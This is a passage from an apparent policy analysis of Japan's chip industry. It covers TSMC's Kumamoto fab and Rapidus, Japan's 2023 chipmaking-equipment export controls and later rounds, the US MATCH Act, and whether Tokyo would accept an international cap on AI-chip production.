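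Where a chip counts as made is open to argument. A die made in Kumamoto might be packaged in Taiwan, and a cap on finished accelerators could count it there. Tokyo would do better under a cap on wafers.

### Could Kumamoto stand in for Rapidus?

A guaranteed allowance for Kumamoto looks attractive to a government that mainly wants insurance against losing Taiwan's chips. TSMC has a proven 3 nm process and plenty of customers, while Rapidus still has trouble with its memory cells. The plant's first phase would match Rapidus's planned starting output of 6,000 wafers per month, probably with a better yield. The original plan's maximum subsidy of ¥732 billion is also much smaller than the ¥2.6 trillion already committed to Rapidus, although METI may add to the Kumamoto subsidy.

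The government's reasoning gives this argument some support. METI says the law behind the Kumamoto subsidies aims to strengthen Japan's strategic autonomy and indispensability, and the first plan it approved under that law was for a TSMC plant. Tokyo evidently accepts that a foreign-owned fab can serve those goals.

It has never treated such a fab as enough, however. METI's strategy gives the two projects separate steps, as do Nohara's account and the industry association JEITA's *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026). The government's spending fits this too. News of its plan to put another ¥400 billion into Rapidus came only four days after METI approved TSMC's 3 nm plant, going by the date of the Tuoi Tre News report.

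Japan has sound reasons for wanting both Rapidus and Kumamoto. TSMC decides whether and when Kumamoto moves beyond 3 nm, and the plant would be most exposed in the crisis Japan fears. In an emergency Tokyo could pass a law to take over the building, but it could not make TSMC's engineers in Taiwan develop the next process. A fab in Hokkaido would also be far from Kumamoto's earthquakes. These reasons are weaker if Rapidus cannot make good chips, and a second working TSMC plant elsewhere in Japan would protect against earthquakes just as well.

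A cap could make Kumamoto a better substitute for Rapidus. In an open market, a 3 nm plant falls further behind every year, and Rapidus offers Japan a chance to keep up. If an agreement also restricted research into new manufacturing processes, as the MIRI draft would, Kumamoto would stop falling behind and Rapidus might never reach 1.4 nm. Tokyo would then give up less by accepting a secure allowance for TSMC's plant and a small one for Rapidus. It would still want the Kumamoto allowance in Japan's name, because otherwise Taipei or TSMC could move the production elsewhere.

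## What the 2023 equipment export controls show

Washington has already asked Japan once to limit its chip industry. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the machines needed for advanced chips and pressed its allies to do the same. China was the largest foreign market for Japanese equipment makers, so agreeing could be expensive. Tokyo agreed, but it wrote the rules in its own way, and they took more than nine months to come into force.

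### From October to July

The American rules of 7 October 2022 targeted logic chips at 16 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the rules listed 11 types of machine used only to make chips this advanced. A Chinese-owned company could still apply to buy one, but American officials would start from a presumption of denial, which amounts to a ban.

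The rules left a gap that Washington needed other governments to close. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The United States used it to stop foreign firms from selling certain advanced chips to China, but not yet to stop them from selling chipmaking machines, as Swanson reported in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (2023). CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Washington therefore wanted the Netherlands and Japan to promise not to fill the orders American firms had given up. It also wanted them to stop selling China their own advanced lithography machines.

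Kazuto Suzuki, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo, describes Japan's reaction to the US rules in a chapter of *The Post-October 7 World* (Allen, Yeon and colleagues, reposted in full by The Republic of Agora, 2023). The White House told Tokyo about the rules several weeks ahead, but they still came as a great shock, and there was not enough time to study their effects. There was some relief that they covered only chips that no factory in Japan made, but it did not last, because American toolmakers soon complained that their Japanese and Dutch rivals were benefiting unfairly.

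That autumn the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told CNBC, "You will see Japan and Netherlands follow our lead", according to Semiconductor Engineering. Bloomberg reported in December that both countries had agreed in principle. In late January 2023 Japanese and Dutch officials came to Washington for talks led by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Swanson's sources said the three governments reached an agreement on 27 January. The Diplomat (2023) reported that a White House spokesman would not tell reporters whether there was a deal.

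Nobody has published the text. Some officials told CSIS that it was better described as an "understanding" because some details were still open. CSIS attributed the secrecy to fear of Chinese retaliation. On 31 January, Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the METI minister, declined to discuss matters "of a diplomatic nature", according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). Two weeks later, according to METI's transcript, he said Japan had not decided to tighten its controls. That may have been formally true, but METI published a draft with 23 detailed technical entries only six weeks later, so the work must have been well advanced.

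METI published the draft ordinance on 31 March and took comments until late April. It issued the final version on 23 May, and the controls took effect on 23 July.

### Twenty-three kinds of equipment

METI counts the new entries by manufacturing step. The examples in the table come from *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) by CISTEC, a non-governmental centre that helps Japanese companies comply with export controls.

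| Step | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum, or from the wafer's surface before the next step |
| Deposition (adding thin films) | 11 | Machines that lay down cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium, or grow silicon in orderly layers |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Machines that heat a film to remove gaps inside it |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners, photoresist coaters for EUV, protective covers for EUV masks, and machines that make the covers |
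| Etching | 3 | Machines that cut fine, deep holes or shape three-dimensional transistors |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern |

METI could not simply restrict "machines for 16 nm chips", because a machine has no process node of its own. The entries instead set limits on what each machine can do. For scanners, the machines that project the pattern, the test uses the wavelength of the light and the numerical aperture of the lens, a measure of how wide a cone of light it can focus. METI controls a scanner using light of 193 nm or longer if

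wavelength in nm × 0.25 / numerical aperture ≤ 45

A typical "dry" scanner, with air between the lens and the wafer, uses 193 nm light and has an aperture of 0.93. The formula gives 51.9, so its maker needs no licence under this entry. An immersion scanner puts water in the gap, which can raise the aperture to 1.35. The formula then gives 35.7, so METI controls the scanner. Since an aperture in air cannot exceed 1, the formula in effect exempts every dry scanner. Nikon, the Japanese maker of immersion scanners, could therefore keep selling its older dry models freely.

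Some of the other entries cover equipment for making gate-all-around transistors, the design Rapidus was about to adopt. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) lists wet etching machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, a selectivity fabs need to make these transistors, and machines that grow the silicon and silicon-germanium layers. Japan was thus making it harder for Chinese companies to reach the generation of chips it was relying on for its own return to advanced chipmaking. No minister gave that as a reason, but it would have made the controls more appealing to METI.

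CISTEC also compared the draft with 3B090, the main American equipment entry. A single Japanese deposition entry covered more than 95% of 3B090, and the other ten deposition entries had no counterpart in it. Domino Theory, a news site, points out that the United States added similar restrictions in October 2023, three months after Japan's took effect. On paper, Japan's list was therefore longer in places than the American list it was supposed to copy. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023) likewise called the range of equipment broader than expected.

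### How the rules avoided naming China

The controls rest on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 lets METI require a licence to export goods that could endanger international peace and security, and Article 25 does the same for technology. The Cabinet's list of controlled goods already had a heading for chipmaking equipment, so METI only had to amend one of its own ordinances. The amendment raised the number of controlled categories of chip equipment from 10 to 33, as Nakagawa and colleagues explain. The Diet did not have to vote, and according to Suzuki it did not take up the issue.

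An exporter needs a licence for any destination, but some licences are much easier to use than others:

| Destination | Licences available for the new items |
|---|---|
| 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan | A bulk licence that covers many shipments |
| About 160 other countries, including China | For most, a bulk licence for one regular customer, or an individual licence for each export |
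| A few of those 160, such as North Korea | No bulk licence |

METI defined the group of 42 without having to judge China. According to CISTEC, the group consists of the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, minus Russia and Japan itself, plus Taiwan and Singapore. China is not a member of the arrangement, so it fell into the larger group with countries such as Brazil.

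When Nishimura announced the draft, he said, "We do not have any particular country in mind," according to METI's transcript. He gave the risk of military use as the reason and spoke of Japan's responsibilities as a country that owns the technology. Asked about the United States, he said the measure was "not intended to keep step with, or follow suit with" the American one. He called it "not an export ban but a control" and expected its overall impact on companies to be limited.

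Few observers believed the part about China. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) said in its headline that the rules were written with exports to China in mind, and in its text that Japan had aligned itself with the United States. METI's own summary of the ordinance is also less categorical than its minister was, saying that the ministry took into account the latest trends in other countries' controls on chipmaking equipment.

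Japan had practical reasons for the neutral wording. Suzuki says that Japan had built its export control law to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which made it legally difficult to single out a country for wider security reasons. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* suggests that both governments also hoped to make retaliation less likely. Japan's foreign minister was about to leave for Beijing when METI published the draft. Some officials disliked the American approach, and one told Reuters, in a remark quoted by Domino Theory, that "there's no need to identify the country."

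China protested even though Japan's rules named no country. On 23 May, its commerce ministry called the measure "an abuse" of export controls and reserved the right to defend China's interests, according to Deng's *Tech war*. On 1 August, nine days after the Japanese rules took effect, China tightened its own controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, also without naming a country. Suzuki writes that the timing led people to believe Beijing saw Japan as a weak link among the countries restraining China.

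### What Japanese firms could still sell

China's share of Japanese equipment sales rose. Reporters questioning Nishimura in early 2023 put it at 33% of overseas sales in fiscal 2021 and at about 30% of exports. It was around 50% of sales in the first three quarters of 2024, according to CSIS (2025). These figures measure slightly different things, but that cannot explain such a large rise. If sales to the rest of the world had stayed flat, a move from 33% to 50% would mean that sales to China had doubled.

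Part of the early increase was stockpiling. In June and July 2023, just before the deadline, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. But stockpiling before the July 2023 deadline cannot explain sales a year later. By then Chinese companies were building many fabs for older chips, using machines they could still buy freely, and they may have been stocking up again in case of further restrictions. American toolmakers also sold more to China, which provided 43% of Applied Materials' sales and 42% of Lam Research's in early 2024, although both companies were under the stricter American rules.

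Nishimura was therefore right about the overall effect on companies, although nobody can say how much more they would have sold without the controls. Domino Theory also cites a study by Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, which found that Japanese export restrictions tend not to reduce Japan's exports, while American restrictions applied to Japanese goods do. This suggests that METI's controls were milder in practice, but it is weaker evidence that METI enforced them carelessly, since a narrow rule can have little effect on total exports even when strictly enforced.

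The mildness was partly deliberate. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* cites a July 2023 Reuters report that METI would not start from a presumption of denial when reviewing licence applications. Suzuki had expected the ministry to refuse licences for China in practice. The sales figures don't settle whether Reuters or Suzuki was right, because they don't separate the 23 controlled types from other sales.

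The rules also left several kinds of business alone:

- Japanese companies could go on repairing machines in Chinese fabs and supplying many spare parts. Washington later asked Tokyo to limit this.
- Japanese engineers living abroad could work for advanced Chinese fabs, which American citizens could not do without a licence.
- METI had no legal power over a machine that a buyer in another country sold on to China. It could ask the exporter to report such a sale, but only as a matter of goodwill.
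- Companies could invest in Chinese chipmaking and report it to the finance ministry afterwards.
- Photoresist, one of Japan's strongest products, was not on the list.

Several of these gaps come from Japanese law. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* explains that the Diet would have to amend the 1949 act to restrict engineers abroad, and pass new legislation to screen outward investment. The government did not ask the Diet to do either, though it had good reason to know that gaps matter. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chip chemicals going to South Korea, and Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their subsidiaries there, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites.

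### Following Washington, or bargaining with it

The request came from Washington. Nakagawa and colleagues, commercial lawyers with no obvious stake, say that Japan and the Netherlands tightened their rules because of American requests. According to Suzuki, Japan's debate about reviving its chip industry had hardly touched on China's military before October 2022. Without the American measure, Tokyo would probably not have controlled these machines in 2023. The outcome also gave the United States most of what CSIS thought it wanted, namely limits on immersion lithography and an obstacle to replacing American machines with Japanese ones.

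This had a precedent. In 1987 American intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers, in breach of the export rules Western allies then shared. Under pressure from the United States and other allies, Japan rewrote much of its export control law. CISTEC, the centre that compared the two lists, dates from that reform.

Still, the idea was partly Japan's own. CISTEC connects the 2023 controls with a June 2021 report by a METI advisory committee, which recommended working on export controls with like-minded countries. In December 2022, before the understanding in Washington, the Cabinet adopted a security strategy that called for stronger controls and described China as Japan's greatest strategic challenge. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Japan's Economic Security Renaissance*, Suzuki later said that American pressure was "a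 good excuse" for the government to accept the limits. His remark suggests the government already had some wish to impose them. Ministers could tell Tokyo Electron that Washington had insisted, rather than defend the policy as their own choice.

Tokyo also used the months of negotiation to protect its companies. While negotiating with the Americans, its officials consulted industry associations and individual firms about which products to include. Suzuki describes the process as one of adjustment, so that the controls would not "contradict its own interests too much". About ten companies needed licences for the new items. Neither the big business federations nor the equipment makers' association publicly opposed the agreement, although Suzuki says the exporters were not necessarily satisfied. Public lobbying is uncommon in Japan, so their silence is only modest evidence that they found the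 result acceptable.

Japan was also cautious because its 2019 restrictions had hurt its exports to South Korea and encouraged Korean companies to make the chemicals themselves. Japanese officials had reason to fear the same in China, and they worried that foreign competitors would take over any sales Japan gave up. The second worry was easier to settle. The United States had restricted its own companies first, partly to show that it would bear the same kind of costs it asked allies to bear. The Dutch joined at the same time as Japan, so ASML could not simply take the orders that Nikon lost.

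Japan's rules resembled the American ones in the machines they listed but not in their effects. Japan added its controls nine and a half months after the United States, left room to approve sales, and did nothing about servicing or engineers. These differences suggest that Tokyo did not merely follow Washington. Commercial interests alone are unlikely to explain the rules either, because Tokyo listed ten kinds of deposition machine that the main American entry left out. The record fits a government that accepted Washington's aim and then bargained over how much it would cost.

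The January understanding is secret, so it is unclear whether Tokyo refused to restrict servicing or Washington had not yet asked it to. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that Japanese and Dutch companies would still be able to sell China goods and services that American companies could not. His testimony shows that people in Washington noticed the gaps at once, which makes it more likely that Tokyo insisted on at least some of them.

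### Was American help with 2 nm part of the price?

The two governments were working together on Rapidus while they discussed export controls. Japan may plausibly have agreed to the controls in exchange for American chip technology, especially since IBM was to supply Rapidus's manufacturing process.

Washington cannot have invented the chip cooperation as a reward for the understanding of January 2023, because the cooperation began before the American controls. METI's *Basic Semiconductor Revitalization Strategy in Japan* lists three earlier steps. On 4 May 2022, Raimondo and Koichi Hagiuda, Nishimura's predecessor, agreed on principles for cooperation on chips. On 23 May a summit meeting announced a joint task force on next-generation chips, and on 29 July ministers agreed on joint research. When METI chose Rapidus that November, its plan already named IBM as a partner. The cooperation and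 the understanding could still be connected, because Swanson reports that the United States had been pressing Japan about equipment sales well before October 2022.

Firmer evidence comes from early January 2023, three weeks before the understanding. Raimondo and Nishimura met in Washington and discussed how to "promote and protect" important technologies through research and export controls. Executives from IBM and Rapidus joined the meeting to describe their work, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Japan's Minister*. In a speech that day, Nishimura said it was "absolutely imperative" to cooperate more closely on export controls. He also called the IBM–Rapidus project "symbolic of Japan-US semiconductor cooperation", as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Japanese official signals that Tokyo will join US in chip ban*.

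Nishimura made a similar connection at home. In February a reporter reminded him of the 1986 semiconductor agreement and asked whether joining the American controls would damage Japan's interests again. He mentioned Washington's old hostility to Japanese industrial policy, but blamed the decline of Japan's chip industry mainly on closed, in-house development and too little investment. He then pointed to the government's support for Rapidus and said Japan would develop advanced chips with the United States and Europe.

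The joint statement that Raimondo and Nishimura released on 26 May 2023, three days after METI issued the ordinance, is weak proof, although it looks like the best official proof available. In METI's *Joint Statement for the Second Ministerial Meeting* (2023), a paragraph on next-generation chips comes directly before one on export controls, but the export-control paragraph deals with Russia, outreach to other Asian countries and human rights. It does not mention chipmaking equipment or China. The two subjects appear together because the same two ministries handle both.

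No published document makes the technology conditional on the controls, but it is reasonable to infer that Japan felt some pressure to agree to them. It had just founded Rapidus, which could not exist without an American partner, and the American official responsible for export controls was also helping the company. Refusing her would have been awkward even if she never made a threat. Rapidus still depends on IBM, so Japan would face the same pressure if Washington asked it to join a cap.

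### Why a cap would be a different request

Japan could accept the American thresholds calmly in 2022 because it made no chips that advanced. By 2029 it expects to have two fabs that can make them, one in Chitose and one in Kumamoto. That reason for accepting the controls will be gone by the time anyone is likely to negotiate a production limit.

The purpose would be different as well. The 2023 controls restrained what Japan sold to others and helped keep China behind the United States and its allies. Japan gave up some sales in return for more security and a slower competitor. A cap would restrain what Japan makes for itself, and if it set shares by past output, it would keep Japan behind Taiwan. At least in the MIRI draft, a cap would also need China's agreement, so Tokyo could not see it as siding with the United States against China.

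METI also kept control of the 2023 rules. It grants the licences and can change the list by amending its own ordinance, as it did again in rules that took effect on 28 May 2025, according to METI. The ministry would lose much of that freedom under a treaty. A treaty would also draw more public debate than the 2023 rules, which covered equipment few voters had heard of, such as selective etching machines. Japan's constitution requires the Diet to approve treaties, and a quota for Chitose would affect a project that ministers have called a national endeavour.

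The 2023 controls are a better guide to how Japan would treat a cap's limits on equipment exports than to whether it would leave its own machines idle, which they did not test. The export limits would involve the same companies and much the same machines as in 2023. Tokyo would probably negotiate in private for months, go through the list of restricted equipment entry by entry with its manufacturers, and insist that American and Dutch toolmakers accept the same limits at the same time. It would also want METI to keep issuing the licences, though the MIRI draft would not allow the ministry to do so alone.

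## How Tokyo has answered later American demands

After the 2023 controls, the United States also asked Japan to restrict the repair of machines already in Chinese fabs. In 2024 it threatened to regulate Japanese machines itself, and in April 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill that would turn the threat into law. Tokyo has added to its control list three times since 2023, but none of the additions restricts repairs.

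### Three more rounds of controls

| In force | Main additions | New chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Electron microscopes for imaging chips, software that turns the images into chip layouts, chips for very low temperatures, quantum computers, technology for gate-all-around transistors | Only the microscopes |
| 28 May 2025 | Advanced chips, materials, design software, test and measurement equipment, quantum items | Yes |
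| 14 February 2026 | Peptide synthesizers, special metal powders, modules containing programmable chips | None |

METI issued additional controls on 8 July 2024, listed by the law firm Baker McKenzie, that cover the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, the design Rapidus is trying to master. The US Commerce Department issued controls on much the same technologies in the week Japan's took effect, so the two governments probably agreed on the list beforehand.

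METI proposed the next round of export controls in January 2025. CSIS's translation, *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025), describes it as more specific and technically detailed than the earlier rules. That year METI also widened its "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for unlisted goods. According to METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025), the ministry can now demand a licence even for a suspicious shipment to one of 27 friendly countries, including the United States and the Netherlands. This could help it stop unlisted goods from reaching a foreign military through a buyer in one of those countries.

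METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2025) describes the 2026 round of export controls. No Wassenaar agreement covers the metal powders and programmable modules in that round, according to Hamamoto's *Japan Export Trade Control Order Amendments (October 2026)* (2026), which cites CISTEC. In 2024, a METI advisory panel had recommended that Japan act with allies when the larger group could not agree. Tokyo has therefore become more willing to join smaller coalitions, and a chip agreement among allies would take that form.

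But Japan has added no chipmaking equipment to its export controls in 2026, and the draft that METI published on 19 October for the next round adds none either. This is weak evidence of resistance, because by early October Washington had published no stricter equipment rules of its own for Japan to match.

### Repairs, and the exemption of 2024

A ban on new sales limits how fast a Chinese chipmaker can expand. A ban on servicing would also reduce its output from the machines it already owns, because they need regular calibration, spare parts and software updates. It would hurt the toolmakers too, since some earn much of their profit from long service contracts.

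Japan has not followed the United States on servicing. Neither the 2024 round nor any amendment in Hamamoto's log from May 2025 to October 2026 introduced a licence requirement for it. Senator Pete Ricketts complained in a statement released by Senate Democrats that American equipment restrictions "are stronger than those of our close allies and partners".

In July 2024 Washington threatened to close such gaps on its own, telling allies that it might extend the foreign direct product rule if companies such as Tokyo Electron and ASML kept supplying China. Tokyo Electron's shares fell by nearly 7.5%, according to *Semiconductors and the US-Japan Standoff* (Hamamoto 2026). Japan and the Netherlands pushed back, and two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the United States would exempt them.

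The exemption became law that December. The Commerce Department extended its authority over foreign chipmaking machines but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from some licence requirements. Its stated reason, according to *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026), was that these governments belonged to the international control regimes and could restrict the key tools themselves. Japan proposed its next set of controls a month later. The stated reason gave Tokyo a clear incentive to keep its own list up to date, though the timing does not prove a bargain.

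Japan kept its exemption without giving up servicing, which is some of the best evidence that it can resist American pressure. However, the Dutch were resisting at the same time, and private promises may have helped. Hamamoto runs a company that sells export-control software, so he has some incentive to stress how unsettled the rules are, but the exemption itself is public record.

### What the MATCH Act would require

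The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, introduced in April, would make that exemption conditional. It had five original cosponsors from each party. Its counterpart is the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The legislation aims to put companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron under the same limits as their American competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026). CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also lists Nikon and Canon among the main targets.

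American officials would first list the advanced fabs in China and a few other "countries of concern", and the machines those countries cannot make in large numbers at comparable quality. They would then press Japan and other allied suppliers to refuse licences for the machines, stop supplying the fabs, and control servicing. If an ally did not comply by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's exports.

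A House committee changed several of the terms in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

| | As introduced | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Equipment covered, at a minimum | All immersion lithography machines, cryogenic etchers and cobalt deposition tools, among others, whatever their performance | Equipment that the US or an ally already licenses with a presumption of denial, plus certain entries on the American list |
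| Chinese facilities covered | Advanced fabs, five chip companies and all Chinese toolmakers | Advanced fabs, certain companies already under American controls and all Chinese toolmakers |
| Licence policy for sales | Denial | Presumption of denial |

The five chip companies are Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The committee removed the names, but SMIC, CXMT and YMTC remain covered through a reference to an earlier law if they were already under American controls. Both versions exempt existing fabs in China owned by non-Chinese companies.

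The licence policy may matter more to Japan than the list. Nikon already needs a licence to sell an immersion scanner to China, but METI can approve one. Under the MATCH Act, METI would have to refuse almost every time. The bill would accept Japanese rules with "the same practical effect", so METI would still issue the licences and could probably keep its neutral wording and avoid naming China. However, if American officials decided that METI had become too lenient, they would have to bring back the American controls within 60 days.

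The deadline would also be tight. Japan's 2023 controls took effect 289 days after the American rules of October 2022. The original bill would allow 150 days, or 240 with the extension, while the committee version would allow 240 days, or 300 with the extension. Some of the work could take longer this time, because the Diet might have to change the law before METI could restrict Japanese engineers working abroad.

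### The penalty for missing the deadline

The MATCH Act's penalty is a broader foreign direct product rule. Normally, a foreign machine's parts bring it under American export law only if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations. The bill would lower that threshold to zero. It would also cover machines made with American technology and those containing a chip presumably designed or made with American tools.

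Suppose a Japanese photoresist coater costs ¥1 billion and contains ¥50 million of controlled American parts. The American share is 5%, so the machine falls outside the ordinary 25% rule. Under the MATCH Act, any American content would be enough to cover it. Replacing the American parts would hardly help, since the machine needs chips to run and almost every chipmaker uses American equipment.

Washington could also stop sales of American components to Japanese toolmakers for use in machines bound for China. The committee version would require officials to write directly to the heads of allied companies, explaining their obligations and the penalties. If Japan later adopted equivalent controls, Washington could lift its own.

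Japan could therefore choose who imposed the restrictions but would have little chance of avoiding them. If it tightened its rules under that threat, this would be evidence of Washington's power over equipment exports, but much weaker evidence that Tokyo agreed with the policy or would accept limits on its own fabs.

### Stuck in Congress

The MATCH Act was not law as of early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, but neither chamber had voted on the bill by early October. Its supporters have since focused on the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

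That route has also been slow. A June amendment containing much of the MATCH Act's text was apparently meant for the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but the version the House passed in July left it out. The Senate's version reportedly included the Act, but a 14 July vote to begin debate, which went 50 to 46 in favour, fell ten short of the 60 votes needed, according to Hamamoto.

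The attempt revived in the autumn. On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told his parliament that linking the Act to the defence bill had made it much more likely to be adopted, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Xinhua gave the deadline for allies as 150 days, so negotiators may be working from the stricter Senate text. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the defence package on 3 December, but it does not list the bills.

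The Act's prospects then worsened again. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said that it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December. If this Congress does not pass the Act before it ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Loud Dutch opposition, little from Japan

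The Dutch government has publicly opposed the bill. In mid-November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later Sjoerdsma told parliament, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it." He argued that the bill went too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

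The European Commission and major EU countries support the Dutch campaign, and Brussels is preparing for a trade confrontation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). IO+ reports that Sjoerdsma planned to lobby in Washington in the second week of December. But in September the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said he was confident of reaching a workable agreement with the Americans.

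No Japanese minister or toolmaker is known to have taken a public position on the MATCH Act, though remarks in the Diet or the Japanese press may have gone unnoticed abroad. Japanese companies have a lot of revenue at stake. Several toolmakers earn more than 30% of their revenue in China, according to Hamamoto, while ASML's share is about a fifth.

This silence does not necessarily mean consent. In 2023 Japanese companies also kept quiet, and their government obtained rules that let them go on servicing machines. Tokyo may be negotiating privately again. It may also be content to let the Dutch take the risks of a public quarrel, since any change they win would probably help Japan. Or it may have decided to comply and is waiting for the final text. We cannot tell from the public record which explanation is right. Hamamoto expects the government to describe any new controls as its own judgement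 while working out the details with Washington, as it did in 2023, but he offers no inside evidence.

Tokyo can use recent sales figures to argue for or against tighter controls. Japan's five largest chip equipment companies sold 10% less to China in the year ending March 2026, their first such decline, according to Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs 'backfire'* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper blames Japan's controls, while Nikkei Asia, its source for the figure, attributes the fall to Beijing's support for Chinese toolmakers. If Nikkei is right, Japan would be giving up a market that is already shrinking, but tighter controls could also make it lose the rest to Chinese competitors sooner.

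### Investment, tariffs and pressure from China

Tokyo also has to consider its wider trade relations with Washington. In September 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in a deal that lowered American tariffs on its goods. The American president chooses the projects and may raise tariffs if Japan declines to fund one. Ryosei Akazawa, now the METI minister, signed the agreement as Japan's tariff negotiator.

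The projects have included a chip plant since October 2026. If it makes AI chips, a cap that counted output by location would count them as American output, even though Japanese money had helped build the plant. A supply-chain arrangement followed in November. Neither the investment package nor the arrangement is known to limit chip production, but both give Washington more ways to penalize a refusal, and a dispute over a cap could easily spread to car tariffs.

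China has meanwhile given Japan reasons to stay close to the United States. In June 2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of a Japanese chipmaking gas (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*).

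### The case that Japan would follow

The best reason to expect Japan to follow Washington into a cap is that staying out might gain it nothing, because it could still be unable to make or sell many AI chips. Rapidus uses IBM's process, and any 2 nm fab needs American machines and design software. If the United States joined a cap and enforced it through the foreign direct product rule, it could cut off machines, parts and repairs to a Japanese fab that exceeded its quota. The rule would probably also cover the fab's ASML and Tokyo Electron machines, because those contain American technology. Rapidus also hopes to sell mainly to American customers, who would be under the cap themselves.

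The MATCH Act makes this threat more believable because a bipartisan majority of a House committee has voted to override the export policy of close allies. If Congress accepted a cap, the act would give it a model for imposing the cap on other countries by setting a deadline, seeking agreement and then applying American controls.

Japan's conduct supports the same conclusion. It adopted the 2023 controls after an American request and has since added to them, apparently in step with Washington in 2024. It has kept all of them, even when sales to China were at stake. Japan also depends on American military protection, which matters more while its relations with China are this poor. A prime minister who expected to need American help in a crisis over Taiwan would hesitate to reject an agreement that an American president had personally negotiated.

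### The case that it would not

Japan has followed Washington mainly where its losses would be moderate. It has resisted American demands on servicing, a steady source of income for its companies, for years. The 2024 threat ended in an exemption, and the MATCH Act has spent eight months in Congress without becoming law. Japanese officials could reasonably conclude that if they wait, American demands often weaken. They could expect the same of a cap, especially one that a later president might abandon.

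A cap would also go further than any American request since 2022, because Japan would have to leave some of its own capacity idle. If China helped to supervise the fab in Hokkaido, as in the MIRI draft, loyalty to the alliance would be a poor reason for Japan to accept.

The dependence is mutual, since American fabs and TSMC's plants need Japanese photoresist and coating machines. Tokyo would be very unlikely to cut off these supplies, because doing so would hurt its own companies and its main ally. To make a cap work, though, American officials would need Japan's help in monitoring equipment and materials, and they could not count on much of it after forcing Rapidus to stop.

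American power is a stronger reason than habit to expect Japan to accept a cap, because Washington could use its control over machines and technology whether or not Tokyo agreed. But an American government would have to be willing to use that control against an ally's flagship project that the United States has helped to build. In 2024 Washington made a milder threat against Japanese exporters and then exempted them. Japan could stay out of a cap for some time if Washington showed the same restraint, but would probably join, late and after a hard negotiation, if the cap were strictly enforced.

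## Terms on which Japan might accept a ceiling

If Japan negotiated hard over a ceiling, it would bargain over the terms. It has twice accepted treaties that ranked it below stronger powers, and both times it asked for something in return and got part of it. In 1922 it accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States or Britain. In 1976 it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes five countries as nuclear-weapon states and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons.

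### Sixty per cent, and a promise about islands

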